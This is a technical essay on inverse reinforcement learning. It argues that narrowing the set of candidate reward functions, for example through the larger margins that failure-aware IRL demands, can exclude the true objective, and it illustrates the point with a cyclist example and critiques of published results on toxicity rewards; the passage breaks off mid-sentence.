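# When Narrowing the Hypothesis Space Moves It Away from the True Objective

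## What a smaller set of candidate objectives does and does not show

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. It looks for a reward function, a rule that scores how desirable each outcome is, that would explain the behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates IRL to revealed preference in psychology and economics, where researchers use choices to infer preferences they can't observe directly. Biologists have applied IRL to animal behaviour, and engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score.

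Large language models raise the same problem. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process without a reward function. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and each transition appends that token to the text. No comparable rule scores the finished answer, because nobody has a formula for helpfulness. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, in which a person has marked the better of two answers, and search for a reward function that scores the marked answer higher. They then train the language model against this learned reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

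### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

A man cycles to work every morning along a canal path that takes 25 minutes, has no traffic and passes a bakery. The main road would take 15 minutes, but it has heavy traffic and no bakery. An observer can record his choice as a preference pair, canal over road, and check which reward functions score the canal higher. This rules out a reward that counts only speed, but leaves one that penalizes traffic, one that values the bakery, and any mixture of the two that outweighs the lost ten minutes. Another year of ordinary mornings would not help the observer choose among the remaining rewards, because they all predict the same choice.

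Several candidates can fit all the available evidence equally well, which is called ambiguity or non-identifiability. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recounts that researchers recognized this at the start of the field. Some of the candidates that fit are useless. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point to the reward that gives every outcome the same score, which makes any behaviour optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, mention another that is always available, which gives zero for whatever the expert did and minus one for anything else.

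For a long time the usual response was to pick one reward by some further criterion. More recent work tries to describe the whole collection, which it calls the feasible reward set. Let π be the policy of the observed expert, meaning the rule for what the expert does in each situation, and let J(π, r) be the total reward that π can expect to collect under reward function r. Lazzati and colleagues define the feasible set as

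{ r : J(π, r) = the highest J that any policy can reach under r }.

The set contains every reward under which the expert could not have done better. For the cyclist, that means every reward under which the canal scores at least as high as the road.

Researchers have good reasons to want fewer candidates than this. Suppose the canal path closes and the man must choose between a quiet lane and a busy street with a bakery on it. Rewards that implied the same choice before now imply different ones. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this under the standard assumptions about behaviour. The ambiguity is harmless while the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but good results aren't guaranteed in a new one. They also distinguish between using IRL to imitate an expert, where inferring the wrong motive is acceptable if the imitation is good, and using it to find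 out what a person or system is really after, where it isn't.

Researchers also have less good reasons for making strong assumptions. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) discusses the same difficulty in policy research, where weak assumptions usually give a range of answers and strong ones give a single figure. He writes that the scientific community rewards strong and novel findings and the public rewards unequivocal advice, which tempts researchers to assume more than they can defend.

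### Four facts about nested sets

A narrowing step replaces a set F of candidate objectives with a smaller subset F′. Proving that F′ is smaller than F does not show whether F′ contains the true objective, because the comparison involves only the two sets.

Write t for the true objective, and let d be a distance between objectives. Assume that F′ still has something in it. Then:

1. The distance from t to the nearest candidate can never fall. Whatever is nearest in F′ was already in F. If t itself was in F, this distance starts at zero and can only stay there or grow.
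2. The distance from t to the farthest candidate can never rise. A cut may remove the worst candidate and cannot add a worse one.
3. The error of the average candidate, or of the one that a selection rule picks, can move either way. It depends on which candidates go.
4. The diameter of F′, meaning the largest distance between any two of its members, bounds the error of every choice from F′ only if t is in F′. When t is a member, its distance to any other member is one of the distances that the diameter caps. When t is outside, no such cap applies.

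Suppose the cyclist's only possible reasons for taking the canal are traffic and the bakery, and we don't know how much weight he puts on avoiding traffic. The candidate weights are 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, and his true weight is 2. A weight above 5 would justify the extra ten minutes by itself. At a lower weight, including his, the bakery has to make up the difference.

Two observers cut the set differently. One finds it implausible that anybody cycles ten minutes further for a bun, assumes traffic alone must explain the choice, and keeps 6, 7 and 8. The other waits until August, when the bakery shuts, sees the man switch to the main road, and keeps 1, 2 and 3.

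| | All six candidates | Cut to 6, 7, 8 | Cut to 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Diameter | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance from the truth to the nearest candidate | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Distance from the truth to the farthest candidate | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Mean of the candidates | 4.5 | 7 | 2 |
| Error of the mean | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |

Both cuts halve the number of candidates and reduce the diameter, or spread, from 7 to 2, so they are equally successful by either measure of size. Yet the first doubles the error of the mean and leaves no candidate within 4 of the truth, while the second reduces the error of the mean to zero. The rows that show a difference in error all depend on knowing that the truth is 2, which is what the observers are trying to find out.

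Cutting the candidates to 6, 7 and 8 made the worst case no worse, but that is true of every cut. It is a very weak defence of this one, which removed only the good options and kept candidate 8, already the worst choice.

A single inequality ties these quantities together. For any candidate f in F′, going from t to f by way of the nearest candidate gives

d(t, f) ≤ (distance from t to the nearest candidate) + (diameter of F′).

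For the set 6, 7, 8, the right-hand side is 4 + 2 = 6, and candidate 8 reaches it. A researcher who reports only that the diameter has fallen leaves out the other term, the distance from the true objective to the nearest remaining candidate. Removing candidates can only increase that distance or leave it unchanged.

The diameter still matters. Skalse and Abate use it to quantify how ambiguous a source of data is, and they show that keeping the true reward in the compatible set is not enough for a good guarantee. If the set has diameter δ, then whichever reward a rule picks from it, the true reward could be at least δ/2 away, because no single pick can be close to both ends. With all six candidates, even the midpoint, 4.5, is 3.5 away from both 1 and 8. A useful guarantee therefore needs a small set that contains the true reward. Skalse and Abate also consider restricting the space of rewards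 to a smaller class, and they show that this cannot increase the diameter. They assume that the true reward belongs to the class, which is reasonable for testing whether their theorems survive the restriction. But the smaller diameter is not a reason to believe that assumption.

The theory of active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to ask a person to label, makes this condition explicit. In *Diameter-Based Active Learning*, Tosh and Dasgupta (2017) equate the worst-case error of any remaining candidate with the diameter of the remaining set. They assume the realizable setting, where some candidate classifies all the data perfectly, so correct labels can never eliminate it. They also argue that the goal should be to reduce how much the remaining candidates differ from one another, not how much prior probability is left in the set.

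In their version of the guarantee for averages, candidates are drawn at random according to some weighting, and the average distance from the truth, multiplied by the weight on the truth, is at most the average distance between two draws. If the truth has been thrown out, its weight is zero, so the left-hand side is zero and the inequality holds however large the error is. With equal weights on the cyclist's candidates, the cut to 6, 7 and 8 lowers the average distance between two draws from about 2.9 to 0.9, but raises the average distance from the truth from about 2.8 to 5.

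Experiments have also found a gap between shrinkage and accuracy. *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) trained image networks on part of a pool of examples and examined the set of labellings that training could reach. The correct labelling lay a non-negligible distance outside every such set, though the distance fell steadily as labels were added. It could fall because the sets were not nested, so each new round of training moved the set as well as shrinking it. The set covered the correct labelling only once the whole pool was in use. The paper conjectures that shrinkage and bias reduction are separate processes, and that the learning algorithm optimizes shrinkage while nobody directly controls bias reduction. A method that only deletes candidates from a fixed list shrinks the set without reducing its bias.

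### Keeping, cutting and outranking the truth

Applying a constraint may remove the true objective from the candidate set or leave it in. If the true objective remains, the procedure may still rank another candidate higher and return that one instead, which is easy to confuse with the true objective having been removed.

Suppose the observer keeps all six weights and reports the one that separates the canal from the road most sharply. The observer reports 8, an error of 6, even though no weight has been eliminated. Kim and colleagues also distinguish between eliminating candidates and selecting among them. Some steps in their method add constraints, which remove rewards from the feasible set. A later step selects the remaining reward with the largest gap in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline they assume is much worse, such as a language model before fine-tuning. The rewards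 that this step doesn't select stay in the feasible set.

The two failures need different repairs. If the true objective is still in the set but ranked too low, one decisive observation can return it to the top. For example, the August switch to the main road removes 6, 7 and 8, leaving only 1, 2 and 3 to select from. If the observer had already cut the set to 6, 7 and 8, the same observation would leave the set empty. Adding constraints never restores a candidate, so the only remedy is to find the faulty constraint and withdraw it.

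Skalse and Abate prove that the size of the candidate set matters however good the ranking rule is, at least where the learned reward has to be exactly good enough for its purpose. If two objectives produce the same data, a rule that uses only the data returns the same answer for both. That answer can be acceptable in both cases only if the two objectives are interchangeable for the purpose, and then no ranking was necessary. A rule can still succeed by luck or because it reflects real knowledge about which objectives are common, but it cannot guarantee an acceptable answer for every possible true objective.

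Removing the true objective t from the set can also be harmless. Doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change anyone's preferences, so a method loses nothing of interest if it discards the original and keeps the doubled copy. Kim and colleagues similarly remove differences of scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one. So t should count as surviving if the set still contains t or something equivalent to it for the purpose in question. The distance d should be zero between objectives that agree on everything that matters, so that the distance from t to the nearest candidate stays at zero when an equivalent remains.

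### Constraints from evidence and constraints from convenience

The August observation and the assumption about buns each halve the cyclist's set of candidate objectives, but only the observation is a finding about the cyclist. Econometricians drew this distinction long ago. In *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) allowed researchers to base a model's restrictions on prior knowledge, and possibly on simplicity, but "not on the desire for identifiability" of the quantity they care about. They regarded this as a matter of scientific honesty.

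In their opening example, two quantities lie on a straight line, and a researcher measures both with error. If the quantities and the errors all follow normal distributions, even unlimited data determine only two means, two variances and a covariance, which are compatible with infinitely many slopes. The researcher has a strong temptation to assume that the first quantity has no measurement error, because this leaves a single slope. All of that added precision comes from the assumption.

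Koopmans and Reiersol also give a way to tell whether data could ever contradict an added constraint. Data could do so if and only if the narrower model, with the constraint, allows fewer observations than the wider model without it. On ordinary mornings, the assumption that traffic alone explains the cyclist's route is untestable, since high and low weights both predict the canal. When the bakery is shut, the assumption becomes testable and turns out to be false for this man.

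Every inference from behaviour needs a behavioural model, an assumed link between what someone wants and what they do. If that model is false, the inference can rule out the true objective even when every observation is accurate. The August switch, for example, is evidence against a high weight only if the man knows that the bakery is shut and chooses accordingly. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes the feasible set as the entire set of objectives that the expert may be optimizing, and takes it to contain the true reward. That follows from the definition only when the expert is optimal, or falls short of the optimum by an amount within a known range.

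Lazzati and colleagues found a case of this within the standard definition. Earlier work required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. Their definition requires only that the expert do as well as possible from the usual starting states. The older set of rewards lies inside the newer one, but it may exclude the true reward of an expert who acts well in every state he reaches and would act poorly in states he never reaches. The newer set keeps that reward. The older set is smaller because it constrains behaviour that no record of the expert's actions contains.

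They also require their algorithm to output two estimated sets instead of one. With high probability, the outer set excludes no reward that could be feasible, and the inner set includes only rewards that surely are. A user who needs a reward that certainly explains the expert should take one from the smaller inner set, while a user who needs the set to contain the true reward should keep the outer one. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly scores an estimated set by its Hausdorff distance from the real feasible set. This is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other, so wrongly removing candidates counts as much as wrongly keeping them. The Hausdorff distance between the cyclist's six candidates and the reduced set of 6, 7 and 8 is 5, because the closest remaining candidate to 1 is 6.

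The 2026 work by Kim and colleagues shows how one method can mix constraints from evidence with constraints from convenience. The method learns from several imperfect demonstrators. For each one, somebody declares a bound on how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible, and the method keeps the rewards that respect that bound. It then intersects the resulting sets, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the joint set but never enlarge it. The paper states a separate assumption that the declared bounds rule out none of the target rewards, so these remain in the joint set. If somebody declares a demonstrator to be within 0.1 of the optimum when its shortfall under the true reward is 0.3, the method removes the true reward as it shrinks the set.

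Where the bounds are sound, this kind of narrowing can improve the recovered reward. Kim and colleagues tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one of them. They scored each recovered reward by how far the known best policy fell short of optimal under it. The average shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to the pooled behaviour, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. These figures are good evidence of progress because they compare the result with a known right answer and don't depend on the size of the feasible set.

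In practice the bounds are often unknown, and the paper recommends treating them as tuning parameters, starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring validation performance and the penalties for violated constraints. This is reasonable engineering, but the bounds then come from tuning rather than from knowledge about the demonstrator, so only the tuning results support the assumption that they do not exclude the true objective. It is similarly unclear whether the true objective satisfies other added requirements, such as the larger margins that failure-aware IRL requires of a learned reward.

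A false constraint can go unnoticed. Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, warn that when a model is wrong, the set of parameters that fit may be empty or spuriously tight, and that readers may mistake the tightness for highly informative data. An empty set is the better outcome because it forces somebody to look for the mistake. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) therefore advises particular caution with very tight results, although the usual instinct is to trust them more.

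Narrowing the set is sometimes unnecessary. Manski objects to the habit of choosing one hypothesis from the many that fit, and argues that a decision-maker can often act reasonably on the whole set. If the town opened a new route with no traffic, a bakery and a 15-minute journey, it would suit the cyclist better than the canal at every weight from 1 to 8. Someone could advise him to take it without assuming which weight is his.

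## Demanding larger margins from a learned reward

Some IRL methods deal with ambiguity by favouring rewards that separate the observed behaviour from its alternatives by a wide margin. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea, which researchers now call max-margin IRL. They assumed that an expert, such as a driver, cares about a known list of features, like collisions and staying in the middle lane, and that the reward is a sum of these features in which only the weights are unknown.

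The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for weights under which the expert beats it by the largest margin. It then trains a new policy to do well under those weights, adds it to the list of policies to beat, and looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin. It repeats these steps until no weights let the expert beat them all by more than a small amount, ε. The square root of the sum of the squared weights can be at most 1. Without this cap, there would be no largest margin, because doubling every weight also doubles the margin.

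Abbeel and Ng guarantee that some mixture of the rival policies performs within ε of the expert under the true reward, whichever of the allowed rewards that is. They did not expect the final weights to match the expert's. The guarantee is enough for imitation, but it is less useful for finding out what the expert was trying to achieve.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used the method for that second purpose. They trained small language models against a known toxicity reward and then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs. For each prompt, they paired a non-toxic output from the trained model with a toxic one from the original model, and required the learned reward to score the non-toxic output higher by a fixed margin. In October 2025 the same group published failure-aware IRL, which requires a larger margin on pairs that the learned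 reward gets wrong or barely gets right. They argue that this shrinks the feasible reward set and recovers the true reward more faithfully.

### How failure-aware IRL tightens the constraints

For each preference pair i, the gap Δ_i(θ) is the score that a learned reward with weights θ gives the preferred output minus the score it gives the rejected one. Ordinary max-margin IRL requires a gap of at least M on every pair, and the experiments used M = 0.8.

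A pair counts as a failure if the current reward ranks its two outputs in the wrong order or scores them nearly equally. Some experiments identified failures using ground-truth labels, which come from outside the method. Others used only the score gaps under the learned reward, and the share of pairs treated as failures fell from 20% to none over 100 rounds.

The method then presses harder on the failures. In its max-margin form, a failure must reach a larger margin, M_fail, while every other pair still needs only M. The maximum-entropy form has no hard margins. It assumes that the preferred output wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/τ)), where the temperature τ sets how much randomness the choices contain, and it charges each pair a loss of

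ℓ_τ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ/τ)).

Failures then get either a weight w_fail greater than 1 or a temperature τ_fail lower than τ. With the extra weight, the combined loss is

L(θ) = (sum of ℓ_τ(Δ_i) over ordinary pairs) + w_fail × (sum of ℓ_τ(Δ_i) over failures).

With the lower temperature, the second sum uses ℓ at τ_fail and drops the weight. In the experiments, the penalty weight on failures started at 10 and decayed exponentially.

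Theorem 1 of the paper states that these changes shrink the feasible set. For the max-margin form, the proof is short and correct, because any θ that meets the stricter requirement also meets the old one, so the new set lies inside the old set. In the maximum-entropy form, a reward is feasible if its total loss is at most a threshold η. Extra weight can only raise the total, so fewer rewards stay under η. This is also correct, but it shows less than it seems to, because doubling the weight on every pair would shrink the set in the same way without changing how the rewards rank by loss.

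The temperature version of the theorem is false in general. Its proof assumes that lowering the temperature raises the loss at every gap, but this is true only when the reward ranks the pair wrongly. Cutting τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the loss from 1.31 to 2.13 at a gap of −1, but lowers it from 0.31 to 0.13 at a gap of +1. A lower temperature therefore reduces the loss on a near-tie in the correct order, even though the method treats that near-tie as a failure. As a result, the set of rewards with loss below a given threshold can grow.

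According to Corollary 1, ambiguity falls. The proof in the appendix shows that the set's diameter, volume and width in a given direction cannot increase when the set shrinks. The appendix also includes the claim that these measures strictly decrease whenever failures occur, which does not follow. For example, if the weights have no upper limit, the diameter is infinite both before and after the set shrinks.

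The main text also states that the distance to the ground-truth reward cannot increase. The appendix does not prove this, and as the cyclist's weights showed, it is true only of the distance to the farthest candidate.

### Scaling a reward up can satisfy any margin

Suppose a linear reward ranks every pair in the labelled order, and the smallest gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected outputs is 0.04. Multiplying all its weights by 100 raises the smallest gap to 4 without changing which outputs it prefers. More generally, let θ be the weights and x_i the features of the preferred output in pair i minus those of the rejected one, so that the gap is θ·x_i, and let M_i be the margin required on that pair. If every gap is positive, cθ meets every margin once c is at least the largest ratio M_i/(θ·x_i).

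So when the weights can grow freely, larger margins remove small-scale copies of a reward but keep large-scale copies of it, and every preference ordering in the original set remains. The true ordering is kept if it ranks all the pairs in the labelled order, but so is every rival ordering in the set. The set is smaller, but it is just as unclear which ordering is correct. According to the paper's appendix, the constant margin in standard max-margin IRL is arbitrary because it can be rescaled together with θ.

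Results from Joselowitz and colleagues show that the raw size of a reward score can mean little. Their better reward for a 70-million-parameter model gave non-toxic sentences an average of 11.06 and toxic ones 1.07. For a 410-million-parameter model, the averages were 7.10 and −18.63. A poor reward for the smaller model, which barely separated the two kinds of sentence, gave both more than 400. A required margin of 5, which they used for the smaller model, is therefore demanding on one of these scales and trivial on another.

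They suggest bounding the range of rewards to reduce the ambiguity. A bound makes margins effective because a reward can no longer meet them by scaling up. But the margins can then rule out the true reward, since it can't scale up either. The cap in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is such a bound, and Joselowitz and colleagues include the same cap in their version. The failure-aware experiments trained a two-layer network for at most 800 passes over the data, with early stopping, which also kept its weights from growing indefinitely.

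### A larger margin that removes the truth

In this example, a reward has two features, freedom from insults and freedom from swearing, and its weight vector has length 1, so each reward corresponds to a direction. At 0 degrees only insults matter, at 90 degrees only swearing matters, and the directions in between are mixtures. The true weights are 0.96 on insults and 0.28 on swearing, which is a direction of 16.3 degrees.

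In the first of two preference pairs, the preferred output is better by 1 on insults and equal on swearing, so the feature difference is (1, 0). In the second, the preferred output is slightly more insulting but contains much less swearing, so the difference is (−0.25, 1). The true reward gives the first pair a gap of 0.96 and the second a gap of −0.24 + 0.28 = 0.04, which puts the second pair's outputs in the right order but nearly tied.

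With a margin of 0.02 on both pairs, the true reward is in the feasible set. Suppose the method then flags the second pair as a failure and raises that pair's margin to 0.3.

| | Both margins 0.02 | Second margin raised to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed directions | 15.1° to 88.9° | 31.0° to 88.9° |
| Width of the set | 73.7° | 57.9° |
| Distance from the truth to the nearest candidate | 0° | 14.7° |
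| Distance from the truth to the farthest candidate | 72.6° | 72.6° |
| Error of the midpoint | 35.7° | 43.6° |

The set is about a fifth narrower, as the theorem requires, but it no longer contains the true reward. To reach a gap of 0.3 on the second pair, a reward must put a weight of at least 0.51 on swearing, nearly twice the true weight. The flagging rule makes this worse. If the learned reward matched the true reward exactly, it would score this pair as a near-tie, so the method would flag the pair and exclude that reward from the next round.

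The theorem would also hold if the cut had been good. If the true direction had been 70 degrees, the true reward would have had a gap of 0.85 on the second pair, easily meeting the new margin, and the midpoint's error would have fallen from 18.0 to 10.1 degrees. When the length of the weights is limited, the true reward can meet a larger margin on a pair only if its own gap on that pair is at least that large. The current learned reward is not a reliable guide to the size of that gap.

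A larger margin can still do harm after the length limit is removed. The true reward can then stay in the set if its weights are scaled to 7.5 times their size, but the method still has to choose one reward, and a common rule takes the smallest weights that meet every margin. In this example, raising the second margin moves that choice from 51.3 to 86.2 degrees and increases its error from 35.1 to 70.0 degrees, even though the true ordering is still in the set.

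### Near-ties and wrong labels

Near-ties are common in preference data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) examined two datasets of answers rated by language models, one with 61,000 samples and one with 7,000. In both, about half the pairs had ratings less than one point apart. The true reward may also give such a pair a small gap, so when a learned reward does, the method can't distinguish from the gap alone between a reward that has missed something and two answers that are about equally good.

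Researchers disagree about what to do with these pairs. Some filter them out. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) deliberately corrupted comparison labels and tested the learned rewards on clean data. More corruption led to higher regret, the loss from acting on the learned reward instead of the true one, and the paper suggests that filtering ambiguous pairs may be necessary. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* argues for keeping the hard pairs but using them differently. It trains the model to prefer one answer over the other only on easy pairs, and on hard pairs it trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, which doesn't demand a large difference in quality. Failure-aware IRL also keeps the hard pairs, but it demands a larger difference on them than on the easy ones.

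A mislabelled pair is even more dangerous, because the true reward gives it a negative gap. The true reward therefore violates any positive margin, and scaling that reward up makes the violation larger. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) reproduces a pair in which a reward model had marked a wrong answer as the preferred one. The language model's implicit reward ranked the two correctly, giving −3.4 to the correct answer and −8.9 to the wrong one. Failure-aware IRL would compute a gap of −5.5, flag the pair, and require a bigger gap in favour of the wrong answer.

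The maximum-entropy form is less sensitive to label errors, because a mislabelled pair raises the true reward's loss without ruling that reward out. With a temperature of 1, a pair with a gap of −1 under the true reward normally adds 1.31 to its loss. At a failure weight of 10, it adds 13.1, as much as about 42 correctly ranked pairs with a gap of 1. If enough labels are wrong, the true reward's loss will exceed the threshold, or the true reward will rank behind one that fits the errors, unless the method has some tolerance for noisy labels.

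Both problems could affect the failure-aware dataset. It contains 20,000 pairs for each model family, and the detoxified model's output is always labeled as preferred. The original model sometimes produces a harmless output too, so the two outputs may be nearly tied under the true toxicity reward, or the original model's output may even score higher. The paper acknowledges that its margin-based flagging can mistake an ambiguous preference for an error, and that external labels can be noisy or biased.

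### Measuring distance to the true reward

The experiments had a known true reward, a public toxicity classifier that the researchers had used to detoxify the models. That makes them a planted-truth test, which tries the method on a case whose answer was fixed in advance.

Comparing two rewards number by number would be misleading, because rewards that differ only in scale would seem far apart. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for standardised reward comparison, proposes a family of distances that avoids this problem. A STARC distance first replaces each reward with a standard version, which removes differences that cannot affect how the reward ranks policies. It then divides out the scale and measures how far apart the results are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

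Skalse and colleagues also proved that the STARC distance limits the damage from using the wrong reward. Suppose an agent switches to a policy that scores at least as well under the learned reward. The loss under the true reward, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. A matching lower bound means that when the distance is large, some such switch would do real damage. Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small simulated environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for one STARC distance, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures.

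The failure-aware experiments used a simplified version of the STARC distance. It subtracts the average from each list of scores, divides by the sum of the absolute values, and adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. The result runs from 0 for identical preferences to 2 for opposite ones. Unlike the full STARC distance, it can penalize harmless differences. For example, adding 5 to the score of every output for one prompt changes no choice between those outputs, but subtracting a single overall average does not remove the shift. The paper's appendix defines STARC differently, as the squared error after fitting the true scores to the learned ones. Under that definition, halving all the learned scores cuts the error to a quarter.

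The main results come from a test set of preference pairs for Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters. F1 and AUC measure how well the learned reward classifies outputs. Higher is better for both, while lower is better for STARC.

| Method | Source of failures | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin IRL | none | 0.747 ± 0.006 | 0.894 ± 0.001 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | none | 0.760 ± 0.007 | 0.885 ± 0.002 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
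| Failure-aware, max-margin | ground-truth labels | 0.749 ± 0.007 | 0.904 ± 0.002 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Failure-aware, maximum-entropy | ground-truth labels | 0.757 ± 0.004 | 0.909 ± 0.004 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Failure-aware, max-margin | its own gaps | 0.770 ± 0.005 | 0.898 ± 0.005 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Failure-aware, maximum-entropy | its own gaps | 0.802 ± 0.005 | 0.922 ± 0.001 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

When the failures came from ground-truth labels, the learned reward moved closer to the true one, by 2% in the max-margin form and 11% in the maximum-entropy form. When the method found its own failures, the learned reward moved farther away, by 24% and 16% respectively, even though F1 rose. An auditor who doesn't know the true reward would usually have to rely on failures the method finds, because ground-truth labels contain some of the information the auditor is trying to recover.

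The paper's text, however, states that the self-supervised variant, which finds its own failures, has the lowest STARC error and reduces misalignment by up to 24% compared with the baselines. In the table, that variant has the two highest errors, and the 24% change is an increase. Either the text or the table must be wrong. If the table is right, the variants that need no outside labels improved classification but made the recovered objective worse.

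The text also reports less variation across random seeds (repeated training runs from different starting points) and presents this as a sign of a smaller feasible set. The ± figures show less variation in F1 for three of the four failure-aware variants, but in STARC all four varied about 3 to 18 times as much as the baselines. Agreement across seeds would be weak evidence anyway, because repeated runs of one training procedure can settle on the same wrong reward. In *The Alignment Auditor* (2026), Bou, Patel and colleagues later turned to a Bayesian framework, in which ambiguity shrinks as a probability distribution over rewards contracts.

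A learned reward can classify well and still be far from the true reward. Suppose the true scores of three answers are 0, 0.1 and 1, and a method pushes the first two apart until the learned scores are 0, 0.6 and 1. Every pairwise comparison is still right, but the simplified STARC distance is 0.55. The error matters when a model has to choose between uncertain results. A coin flip between the worst and best answers has an average true score of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the middle answer, but under the learned reward the middle answer scores higher, 0.6 to 0.5. Forcing larger gaps between answers whose true scores are close would produce this kind of error, so it is a plausible explanation for the results in the table, though the experiments did not test it.

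### What the method improves

The failure-aware version of maximum-entropy IRL that finds its own failures classifies toxic comments more accurately than the ordinary version. On 10,000 comments from a separate toxicity dataset, its reward was right on 1,001 comments where the ordinary one was wrong, and wrong on 457 where the ordinary one was right, a net gain of 5.4 percentage points. This is a good reason to prefer it for a toxicity filter.

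The method also rests on a sound idea. A pair that the current reward ranks wrongly is evidence against that reward, if the label is right, and many easy pairs add little because almost every candidate already fits them. The paper's pair-mix analysis supports this. It held the total number of pairs fixed and varied the share that paired a toxic output with a non-toxic one. When that share was low, most pairs compared two harmless outputs, and failure-aware IRL did about as well as the baselines or slightly worse. Once a moderate share of pairs differed clearly in toxicity, it improved fastest and reached the lowest STARC distance, although the paper measured this distance on the training data. We would expect this pattern if the extra pressure helps on informative pairs and does harm on near-ties.

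The most practical result comes from retraining SmolLM2-360M, another small language model, with different rewards. About 6% of its outputs were toxic after training with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. The failure-aware reward closed more than half the gap between the other two.

What the result implies about recovering the objective is unclear, because the paper calls the successful reward only "failure-aware" and doesn't name the variant used in the runs. If the failures came from ground-truth labels, the result fits the lower STARC distances in the table, but the method used labels that an auditor would lack. If the method found its own failures, it may have reduced toxicity with a reward farther from the truth than the baseline's. The table can't settle this because it describes a different language model.

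Larger margins could speed up training by spreading out the learned reward's scores, without bringing the reward any closer to the true one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that training is slow when a reward gives a language model's outputs nearly equal scores, however accurate the reward is, and that a more accurate reward is not always a better teacher. Skalse and colleagues give a related reason not to judge a learned reward by the policy it produces: such a test mixes errors in the reward with the effects of training.

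The group's earlier experiments had already shown that retraining can succeed without recovering a unique objective. When Joselowitz and colleagues retrained their 70-million-parameter model with a recovered reward, 4.05% of its outputs were toxic on one benchmark, against 4.19% with the original reward, a difference well within the variation between runs. The same procedure had produced eight rewards with F1 scores above 0.80 that differed in how strongly they punished toxic sentences and rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues welcomed this variety and suggested that a developer could choose among the rewards or combine them. That is a sensible way to build a less toxic model, but it doesn't show which of the eight, if any, matches the reward used to train the original model.

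## Assuming how behaviour reveals preferences

Choices alone never show how much better the chosen option was. An observer has to assume a behavioural model to infer a reward from them, and different models can produce sets of candidate rewards that don't overlap from the same accurate record.

Suppose the cyclist takes the canal path on nine mornings out of ten and the main road on the tenth, although nothing has changed. Let the gap be his reward for the canal path minus his reward for the main road, on a fixed scale.

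| Behavioural model | Assumption | Gaps that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | He never takes a worse option | 0 |
| Boltzmann rationality, β = 1 | He takes better options more often, by a set formula | 2.2 |
| Bounded shortfall | He loses at most 0.1 on average | −0.11 to 1 |

A man who never takes a worse option would mix the routes only if they were equally good. Boltzmann rationality makes the probability of each option proportional to e^(β × value), where β sets how reliably he picks the better one and equals 1/τ in the loss that failure-aware IRL uses. If β = 1 and he takes the canal nine times as often as the road, then e^gap = 9, so the gap (the canal's value minus the road's) is about 2.2. Under the bounded model, he loses a tenth of the gap on average if the canal is better and nine-tenths if the road is better, so any gap from −0.11 to 1 keeps his average loss within 0.1.

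If he is Boltzmann-rational with a gap of 2.2, he loses 0.22 on average. The optimality model and the bound of 0.1 would both exclude his true reward but leave other rewards in the set, so the observer would get no warning.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy as the three most common behavioural models in IRL. Under maximal causal entropy, the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for unpredictable choices. For a single choice, this works like Boltzmann rationality. Over a sequence of choices, the agent also gains from keeping its options open, so it may favour a step that a pure reward-maximizer would reject. Human data differ detectably from the data these models generate, so all three are false to some degree. Learning the behavioural model from the same data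 as the reward does not easily solve this problem, especially if the learner prefers simple answers.

A behavioural model can fit the data well and still be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses the term behavioural misspecification for cases where the person did not choose in the way the model assumes. The model still implies a well-defined reward in such cases, but that reward may not be the person's own. If it isn't, more data make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

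### Several imperfect demonstrators

The method of Kim and colleagues uses the bounded model. It describes each demonstrator by an occupancy d, the share of discounted time that the demonstrator spends on each combination of situation and action. The return under a reward r is the sum of r weighted by d, written r·d, and the shortfall is

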